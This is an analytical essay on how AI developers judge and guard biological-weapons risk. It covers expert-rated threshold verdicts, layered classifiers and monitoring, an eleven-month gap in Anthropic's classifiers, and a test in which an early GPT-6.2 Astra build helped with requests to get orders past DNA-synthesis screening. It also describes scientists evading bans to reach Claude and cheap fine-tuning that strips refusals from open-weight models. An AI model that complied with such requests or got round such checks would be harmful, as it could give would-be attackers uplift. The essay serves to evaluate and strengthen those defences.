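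The gap also has to remain once the team's own skills are included. A well-resourced team has people who can spot a flawed plan or pick one good idea out of ten, so a model with poor judgement might still give them what they lack. But the rare specialists may be needed precisely to judge which new ideas are good. When Mythos 5 went beyond the published literature, its users needed expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. The general microbiologists in the crop exercise seem to have managed this fairly well, but their task was to defend a crop, which differs from designing a weapon.

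In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. That case concerns a known type of weapon, so it proves little about CB-2. But good scientific judgement is also hard to put into words, and a company that relies on a team's lack of it for safety could be wrong in the same way.

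### Restrictions without the classification

Despite the "not crossed" finding, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A less capable Claude model handled the blocked requests, and vetted researchers could apply for fuller access to Mythos 5. Anthropic later applied the same expanded safeguards to Mythos 5.1, but not to the weaker Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that beneficial research is often hard to tell from harmful research. Sophisticated attackers can exploit this by making a dangerous task look like an ordinary one. The paper also cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Blocking only openly dangerous requests will do little to stop attackers of that kind.

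The decision resembles the one about Opus 4, since Anthropic was unsure and added protection. But in 2025 it left open whether the model had crossed the threshold, and its written rule required it to act as if it had. In June 2026 it reached an answer, admitted that the answer was uncertain, and chose to add safeguards that the answer did not require. Anthropic was about as cautious both times, but the later commitment is weaker because a company can more easily relax a safeguard it chose than one its own rule requires.

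The expanded safeguards also leave part of the danger in place, because restricting the public's questions does not prevent anyone from stealing the model. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5, and thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by theft. States are also among the attackers most likely to have the resources that CB-2 assumes.

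Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market, and it was working on better protection. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model, "with significant uncertainty". That assessment may be reasonable. But if Anthropic had treated Mythos 5 as it treated Opus 4, it would have had to show that its protection met the higher threshold, and it is far harder to show that protection works against a state than against a novice.

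Anthropic's approach has some merit. A company that can only classify a model as having crossed a threshold or not may do too much or nothing at all, and Anthropic found a response in between. Anthropic thinks it can spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is sensible when all the safeguards the threshold would require are in place. For CB-2, only some are, because Anthropic expanded its restrictions without strengthening security against states.

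### Who judges, and by what number

These verdicts depend heavily on a few people. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, and one put it at the bottom of the scale while the other two put it near the top. A chemist who was tired, or bad at using language models, could have changed the average by a full point. The exercises for Mythos 5.2 were larger, but the graders still had to estimate how long unfamiliar work would take someone else.

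Anthropic defends its use of expert assessments by arguing that easier methods would not be adequate. It considers its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for models of this class, since they may not capture what happens in real research. The results support this view. Mythos 5 performed at the level of leading specialists in the American job market on a task about designing biological sequences, but experts found it weak at coming up with new ideas.

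If the judgement has to rest on expert opinion, though, outsiders have more reason to check it, because nobody can reproduce an expert's impression from a published score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, and Anthropic published METR's findings. The system card contains no comparable independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an external audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

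Mowshowitz accepts the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher score would have changed it. The scores go up with each model, and each time Anthropic decides that they have not gone up enough. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, and he is not convinced that the method will give advance warning of a model that crosses the threshold.

Anthropic's verdict depends on a model's weaknesses in invention and judgement, for which it sets no numerical threshold. It does set thresholds for other tests, but these do not decide the verdict. On the sequence task, for example, it considers a model's performance notable if it beats three-quarters of a group of 57 people. Mythos 5 did so, but the verdict did not change because Anthropic regards this as only one of the skills a weapon-maker would need.

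On the experts' scale, a 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. Anthropic could announce beforehand how many 4s, from how large a panel, would count as crossing CB-2. Any such number would be a little arbitrary, and experts might hesitate to give a 4 if they knew what it would trigger. But committing to a number in advance would make it harder for the company to find a reason afterwards to discount a worrying result.

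### Warning levels below CB-2

Another remedy would be to set warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. A developer would promise to strengthen its safeguards when a model removed a particular bottleneck, even if others remained. It would judge this by measurements such as how long teams take to finish a task or how often experts have to correct the model. Partial evidence would then be a reason to act, whereas with CB-2 alone a company can always call such evidence incomplete.

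Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels already work roughly like this. At Anthropic, such a level might have made the restrictions on Fable 5 mandatory instead of voluntary. A company that reached the level and did not want to act would also have to explain why.

Choosing a good measure is hard. Graders estimated that the work in the June exercise, which tested Mythos 5, would take 72.5 working days without AI. They estimated 15 days for the November exercise, which tested the more capable Mythos 5.2. The tasks were different, so the estimates can't be used to compare the models. But a warning level set at 20 working days would have applied to Mythos 5 and not to Mythos 5.2.

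To avoid this, a developer would have to give each new model the same tasks and keep those tasks secret, so that later models could not learn the answers in training. The developer would also need enough teams that one gifted participant could not trigger the warning. Someone would still have to decide how much time saved is too much. Experts would probably disagree, but they could at least debate the limit before anyone saw the results.

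## Safeguards as the condition of release

Developers that could not rule out a danger have seldom withheld the model. They released Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and, in 2026, Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Precaution has mostly changed the conditions of release, so a company that can't rule out a danger has to be able to tell whether its safeguards would work if the danger were real.

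Safeguards are easier to test than dangerous ability in one respect. A company can attack its own safeguards as often as it likes and pay other people to do the same, while nobody can safely test a weapon. But the safeguards have to hold against people the company has never met, for as long as the model is available. As with its tests of dangerous ability, Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard.

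### The layers

The most basic safeguard is refusal training. A developer shows the model many dangerous requests with the refusals it should give, or rewards it for declining, until it declines similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists this among the measures that appear in every member's safety framework. Refusal training has the advantage of staying with the model wherever it runs. But it changes the model's behavior without removing its knowledge, so a cleverly worded request, or jailbreak, may still get an answer.

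Some developers try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data. The Forum warns that a model needs much of the same material to help with vaccines, and that it may infer the missing parts from what remains.

Classifiers work outside the main model. Anthropic's classifiers check the user's request and the model's answer in real time, and can stop the exchange. The company trains them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, using a written set of rules that it calls a constitution. Someone who has tricked the main model into answering still has to get the answer past the classifiers.

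OpenAI sorted biological content into three levels for ChatGPT agent. Teran compares them to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. OpenAI blocks direct requests for help with weapons and allows basic science. The middle level covers material with both legitimate and dangerous uses, for which the model usually gives only a general answer.

Monitoring covers what an account does over time. OpenAI concluded that building a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives its software and staff time to notice. The company can then suspend the account or, in extreme cases, contact the police. Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who find faults in its classifiers and exchanges information about threats with other organisations.

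Classifiers and monitoring work much better together than apart. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and an attacker needs fifty answers. The attacker would have to make about 5,000 attempts, and the classifier would block about 4,950 of them. An account with thousands of blocked requests about weapons should be easy to spot, but without monitoring the attacker could keep trying until they had all fifty answers.

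Rapid repair is meant to fix faults that people find after release, and both companies expect some. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many similar ones and train a new classifier on them. This works only for jailbreaks the company finds out about, and it can't take back answers the model has already given.

All of these layers work only if people use the model through the company. Someone who stole the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without classifiers or monitoring. For ASL-3, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes it more likely that somebody stops a theft in progress. A one-terabyte file, for example, would take about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits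 per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second.

The Forum argues for using several layers because they should fail independently. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if one fault disables all three, they are no better than a single layer. Counting layers is therefore a poor way to judge the strength of a defence until someone has checked which weaknesses they share.

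### What ASL-3 does not try to prevent

ASL-3 has a narrow scope. Anthropic mainly aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work repeatedly and let someone extract a long chain of useful instructions. It did not aim to stop every jailbreak, block single facts that anyone can look up, or prevent harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. The security measures were mainly meant to guard against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups.

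The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense for the novice threshold. A novice needs help at many steps, so a trick that produces one forbidden answer and then stops working is of little use. A universal jailbreak is much worse because it lets the attacker avoid the thousands of blocked attempts that would otherwise expose them.

A safeguard that tolerates an occasional leak makes less sense against experts. A trained team might be stuck on one hard problem, and a single leaked answer could be enough to solve it. Such a team can also pass off its questions as ordinary research, which is why Anthropic chose a much wider block for Fable 5.

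### One model with two sets of restrictions

The wider block applies only to Fable, the public version. Mythos, the version for vetted users, is the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept the division between the two versions in its September 2026 launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*.

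When a biology question to Fable is blocked, a less capable model answers it instead. Since the summer of 2026, that model has been Opus 5. Anthropic calls the switch a fallback. Someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the question were refused, and the company can accept more false alarms.

The fallback's safety depends on Opus 5, the model that answers instead of Fable. Anthropic places Opus 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2, so sending it a question is meant to remove the additional danger from Fable, which concerns novel weapons. The risk of a novice making a known weapon remains, and Opus 5's own classifiers have to guard against it.

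Biologists had to wait longer than cyberdefenders for the version with fewer restrictions. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported only a plan to let selected researchers work without the biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards. By September, Anthropic had set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first participants, but Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of American organisations. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme, and organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2.

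OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Trusted access is meant to address a basic weakness of classifiers, which is that two people can ask the same question for opposite reasons. A company can check who is asking, where they work and whether their laboratory is properly run, but it can't check what they will do later, and a respectable employer is weak evidence about an employee. Teran asked in 2025 how OpenAI would vet researchers without shutting out legitimate ones. Neither company has published much that would let outsiders judge how well its vetting works.

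If a company relaxes the classifiers for a vetted user under trusted access, the model's own refusals matter more. A late test of an OpenAI model showed that these refusals can disappear without anyone intending it.

### A fault in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before OpenAI released it. OpenAI supplied the model in several configurations. Some had all the safeguards of the public release, and one had the biology classifiers turned off, which let SecureBio see how the model behaved when its training was the only safeguard.

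In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help get dangerous orders past the checks that synthetic DNA suppliers run. With the classifiers off, the early version refused 2.1% of the requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio pointed out that the same help might also work for the dangerous material.

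SecureBio reported this on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and the new model refused every request on the test even with the classifiers off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. In the configurations with full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user of the early version would probably not have got this help either.

If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have seen a perfect score and missed that one layer of safeguards had almost disappeared. That gap would have mattered as soon as someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted user.

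The quality of the repair is less clear. OpenAI produced it within a week of the report, and a model can learn to refuse the kind of request in one test without becoming more careful in general. A score of 100% also doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who kept rewording the requests on the test. Still, an outside evaluator found a serious fault and the developer corrected it before release, which is how this kind of testing should work.

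### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's own classifiers had a larger gap. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's second Risk Report, reported in August 2026 that the blocking classifiers had not run on any of this traffic between May 2025, when the company introduced them, and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

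The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping. Staff could then find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. When one fault can disable several layers together, they protect no better than a single layer. Contractor vetting, which might have served as another layer, was also weak. Outside vendors did it, and many of them had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers covered by the novice threshold.

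After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, accounted for 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which Anthropic had asked people to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content might have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

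Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, given how much help a novice would need. But the review was least thorough where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic accepts that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and a role in those exercises would have given them an excuse to ask for dangerous help. Staff read only 30 of about 378 transcripts from those exercises. If 35 of the 378 had been worrying, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

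In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary with the same name as the document it discusses, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. A one-step change may seem small given that a main safeguard was missing for eleven months. It fits Anthropic's view that little or no misuse took place, but a risk rating should also reflect what could have happened. Anthropic also drew the broader conclusion that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

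In another failure on the same contractor platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them Mythos Preview had no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the access. The company learned of it from an outside tip and then shut it off within 90 minutes.

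All of this is public only because Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found some of the contents alarming but called Anthropic's report a moderately positive update overall, since he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit to them all. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosures therefore don't show that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than those of companies that have disclosed less.

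### Five cases of worrying research

Tests show how safeguards respond to people pretending to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five real cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported a weapons programme. All five involved people who had got around Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries. None involved Fable or Mythos, which have the strictest safeguards, so the cases don't show how well those safeguards work.

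One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. In the proposed research, civilian scientists at a military institute would try to make a virus spread more easily and resist immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, and banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer later arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer requests that Claude would refuse, and used Claude to write much of the software for this. Although the classifier had worked as intended, the project continued, and Claude helped edit some of the research.

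Another researcher spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude about how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher did all the work on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left under ordinary safeguards in 2025. Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have. The classifiers succeeded in this case. The case also supports the decision to treat Sonnet 4 differently from Opus 4, if Anthropic is right about how little Sonnet 4 helped.

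In the remaining cases, the classifiers mostly did not block the work. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins in state-supported programmes with largely medical aims. One told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports.

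Anthropic says its classifiers allowed the toxin work by design, because they are meant to keep known weapons of mass destruction away from novices, and these were experts working on new compounds. That explanation fits the stated aims of ASL-3. It also means that Opus 5, which takes over Fable's blocked biology questions, will help an expert with a lot of research that worries Anthropic.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Volz goes further in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a report for The New York Times, describing the cases as "several potential plots", but also reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The company treats the cases as evidence that scientists connected with hostile states want to use its models, not that an attack is imminent. When it searched 30 days of activity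 linked to institutions of such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Five cases can't show how often the safeguards fail, because Anthropic can describe only the cases it found and would have missed anyone who hid their purpose well. They do show that a request may not contain enough information for a classifier to judge its purpose. The request about weakening a virus was probably harmless, but no filter could have confirmed that from the text alone.

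Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its argument that a classifier can't determine a user's intentions is convincing, but it is less certain that vetting can. Someone who intends harm may work at a credible institution, and a state with a weapons programme can put a respectable laboratory's name on an application. Anthropic itself notes that thousands of scientists worked for the Soviet weapons programme, most believing their research was basic or defensive. A scientist who believed this could answer an interviewer's questions honestly and still pass. Limiting trusted access to American organisations, as Anthropic did at first, reduces this problem but excludes most of the world's biologists.

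Anthropic also says it needs to keep records of what people do with its models in order to identify misuse. Companies with confidential data dislike this, and in September Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no records kept while it finished a new system. Under that system, customers store the records on their own servers, automated software checks them, and by default the customer carries out any human review. This may be a fair compromise for a bank, but it would be a weaker check on a laboratory whose own managers were misusing the model.

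### What over-blocking cost

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology, admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and said that it would relax them over time. It later explained that it had started with a very broad classifier so that people could use the model for other things while the company worked on a better one. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In effect, because Anthropic was unsure of its classifier, biologists went without most of the model's help in their field so that other users would not have to wait.

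The safeguards affected other users too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions. This gave Anthropic a commercial as well as a scientific reason to loosen the safeguards.

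The safeguards affected professional biologists the most. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers cheaper access and credits of up to $50,000 a project, but people in biology and chemistry could use only the Opus models, though Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* mentioned possible exemptions for projects that triggered the biology classifiers.

It is hard to say how much research this held back, because Opus 5 is a capable model. One result suggests what was at stake in molecular design, one of the subjects that Fable passes to Opus 5. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories tested the designs and nearly half worked, compared with a usual rate that Anthropic puts at 10–15%.

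### Two loosenings and their justification

Anthropic first relaxed the biology safeguards on 7 August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology then went through. Requests about virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional research still went to Opus 5.

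The company's justification was that the original classifier had a wide safety margin, so it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. A classifier that distinguishes harmless from dangerous requests more accurately needs a smaller margin. On this account, the company had only stopped blocking harmless requests and had not decided to accept more danger.

The second reduction came with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the new model had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic called the safeguards equally robust. Fable 5.1 already used the August classifier, so this reduction came on top of the August one. If the company measured both changes in the same way, about 15 of every 100 biology blocks at launch would have remained after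 August, and about nine after November.

Anthropic may well be right that it lost no safety. The launch classifier was so broad that most of what it blocked must have been harmless, and the research that worried the company most stayed off limits. But the published figures measure only how much less often users are blocked. Dangerous requests are so rare that the total number of blocks is almost no guide to how many of them are caught. If the launch classifier blocked 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, a new one that blocks 15,000 has cut blocks by 85% whether it still catches all ten or none.

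Anthropic wrote in August that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous requests. "Generally" is a rather weak assurance for a block that exists because one mistake could be catastrophic, and Anthropic gave no miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that get through.

### What would show that safety was kept

The most direct evidence would be the miss rates of the old and new classifiers on the same large set of dangerous requests, which neither had seen in training. The set would have to be large because good classifiers make few mistakes. If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, a test with 300 such requests will find no misses about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 requests therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. To support a claim that it is below one in a thousand, the company would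 need a perfect score on about 3,000.

"Equally robust" is a claim of equivalence, so Anthropic would have to set a margin beforehand, as in a trial meant to rule out uplift, and show that any loss of robustness was smaller than that margin. It could publish the result without publishing any of the requests.

Even a good miss rate covers only people who ask once and give up. Skilled testers would also have to attack the old and new versions for the same length of time, and the company would have to report whether anyone found a universal jailbreak and how long it took. Anthropic did something close to this for cybersecurity before releasing Fable 5.1. It had two outside organisations test the safeguards, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and it reported no critical jailbreak. The launch announcement describes no such test of the biology safeguards, only a reduction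 in false alarms.

After loosening a classifier, a company could also check it on real traffic by having experts read a random sample of the biology requests that the old version would have blocked and the new one allows. If they read 3,000 and found nothing dangerous, the share of dangerous requests among the newly allowed ones would probably be below one in a thousand. That could still be a lot of requests on a popular service, so the company would have to estimate their total number as well as their share.

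The contractor gap calls for a much simpler test of whether the classifiers are running. A company could regularly check every route by which people reach a model, including those for staff, contractors and trusted users, by sending harmless requests that the classifiers are set to block. If any request got an answer or left no record, the company would know that day. A better classifier would not have helped with the 133 million exchanges that bypassed it.

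## Open-weight models, where release cannot be undone

Most of these safeguards need a company between the model and its user. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so after release the developer can't run a classifier on other people's computers and has no user accounts to suspend. If somebody finds a dangerous fault a month later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, notes that there is no way to roll back all the existing copies.

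When Anthropic could not rule out a danger from Opus 4, it added safeguards and released the model. A company with the same doubt about an open-weight model can add few safeguards that last, so the cautious choice is usually to keep the weights private, at least for a while, since it can still publish them later. Google DeepMind needed about three months to resolve its doubt about Deep Think. If it had published the weights in August 2025 and learned in November that the model was dangerous, it could not have taken them back.

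A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples), which can remove that training's effect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single skilled team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model for people without such skills to download.

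A framework by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, advises developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. It also advises them to treat such a model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of tested ability than a hosted one, because attackers will have direct access to the model.

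### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had to make this judgement in August 2025, when it wanted to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. About three weeks earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence about a model that an attacker has altered. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become.

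The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that this did not make the model less capable. The team then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser, which had improved earlier models' results. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

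OpenAI compared the altered model with a version of o3, its own hosted model, that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Of the three, SecureBio's tests included only DeepSeek R1.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
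| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing faults in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below the High level, because o3 was below it and the altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. It also concluded that the release would add only a little to the biological capabilities that anyone could download, because other open models were already nearly as good. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

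The first conclusion leaves less room for error than it seems to. OpenAI had said in July that its earlier models were already close to High, so if the tests made even a modest underestimate, gpt-oss could in fact be at High. I doubt these results would have cleared the model under Anthropic's rule.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited and their software tools fairly simple. They also didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. More importantly, an attacker in 2028 will be able to use that year's methods on the same weights. If better methods make a hosted model more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open model can't do that for copies people already have, so the estimate has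 to hold for as long as anyone keeps one.

However, the imagined attacker was far more capable than the novice in OpenAI's threshold, and the altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. These facts are less reassuring because most of the improvement came from removing the refusals, which an attacker can do cheaply, and adding the browser, rather than from the expensive biological training.

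### When each release adds only a little

OpenAI's second conclusion was about marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the danger from what people can already get. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was broad agreement by early 2025 that open models should be judged this way. The argument is good as far as it goes. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one barely hinders them, but it deprives everyone else of a model they could study, adapt and run on private data.

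Open-weight models can sometimes be used where closed ones can't. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models instead. In 2024 the NTIA, an American government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if they became more capable.

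Marginal risk is harder to measure. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the rival open models without it, so its comparison probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss would add. A comparison with a hosted model can understate the added risk, because a model with the same test score can be more dangerous when its weights are public. Someone who tries to get dangerous help from o3 has to deal with OpenAI's safeguards and may lose their account, while someone who has downloaded an equally capable model can keep asking in private.

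The bigger problem is that the baseline for marginal risk rises with each more capable release, so small additions can accumulate unnoticed. If ten open models came out in turn, each scoring three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it, the tenth would be 30 points above the starting point. Some of the tests of gpt-oss had margins of error of several points, so each developer could honestly report that its model was about level with what was already public. The models could even come from ten different companies, none of which had ever released anything that looked like a large step.

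Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to High or beyond without any clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's definition of High, avoids the problem. If developers measure all ten models from the same starting point, the tenth shows a gain of 30 points, however little it improves on the ninth. But a fixed baseline can't show whether withholding the tenth would reduce the risk when the ninth is already public.

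Developers therefore need both measurements. The marginal one estimates what a company would prevent by withholding its model, and the fixed one shows how much danger the whole series has created. A company could set in advance a total level of uplift above which it would not publish weights, even if its own model added almost nothing. Tse and colleagues recommend a weaker measure: a periodic review of whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release.

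The marginal-risk argument is also least convincing for the best open model, because no equally capable model is already available to download. But withholding it might delay attackers only until a competitor catches up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity, leading open models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months. These figures don't measure the gap in biology, but if it is similar, withholding a leading model would probably delay attackers by months rather than years.

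### RAND's tests of open models

By 2026 the accumulation that Wallace and colleagues had warned about was well under way. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, tested several open-weight models with her team. They found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra thinks many capable actors could get a highly capable model and strip out its refusals.

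Guerra gave no scores when she described the study, so "comparable" could cover a fairly wide gap. But OpenAI and Anthropic treat the leading hosted models of 2026 as having crossed the novice threshold. If open models are anywhere near them, people can already download models with roughly the level of ability that those companies think requires classifiers and monitoring. A developer that argues its new open model adds little may well be right, but only because earlier releases have already made so much of that ability available.

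Getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack, so Guerra doesn't conclude that an attack is easy. The size of the best open models may also protect against novices for a while. Tse and colleagues think the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. I find this only partly reassuring because, as they say, somebody else can do the difficult modification, and a novice who gets the modified model then has to run it but doesn't have to alter it.

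RAND proposes putting obstacles at other points on the path to harm as well. Its August 2026 strategy, summarised in a press release (RAND, 2026), has nine measures, including safeguards for open models, wider screening of orders for biological materials and a faster response to outbreaks. Screening and outbreak response don't depend on who controls the weights, so they would still work after an open release. But RAND warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build, and a developer deciding whether to publish this month can't count on those yet.

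### What developers disclose before release

Few developers of open models have published anything like OpenAI's worst-case test. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A developer may have run tests that it didn't publish, but then outsiders can't tell whether its decision to release was careful.

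The leading Chinese developers matter a great deal here because they produce many of the strongest open models. In 2025, Epoch AI found no published biological evaluation results from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes the release as having "a lack of guardrails". Moonshot says the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but performs at the frontier in some categories.

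Z.AI has published more about how it decides. It announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and opened access in stages, citing the risk of harmful uses. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release lets a company find problems while it can still act on them, and stop at any stage before the last. It is probably the closest thing open-weight developers have to a precautionary classification. But Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, give no results from those evaluations and don't say whether the partners looked at biology.

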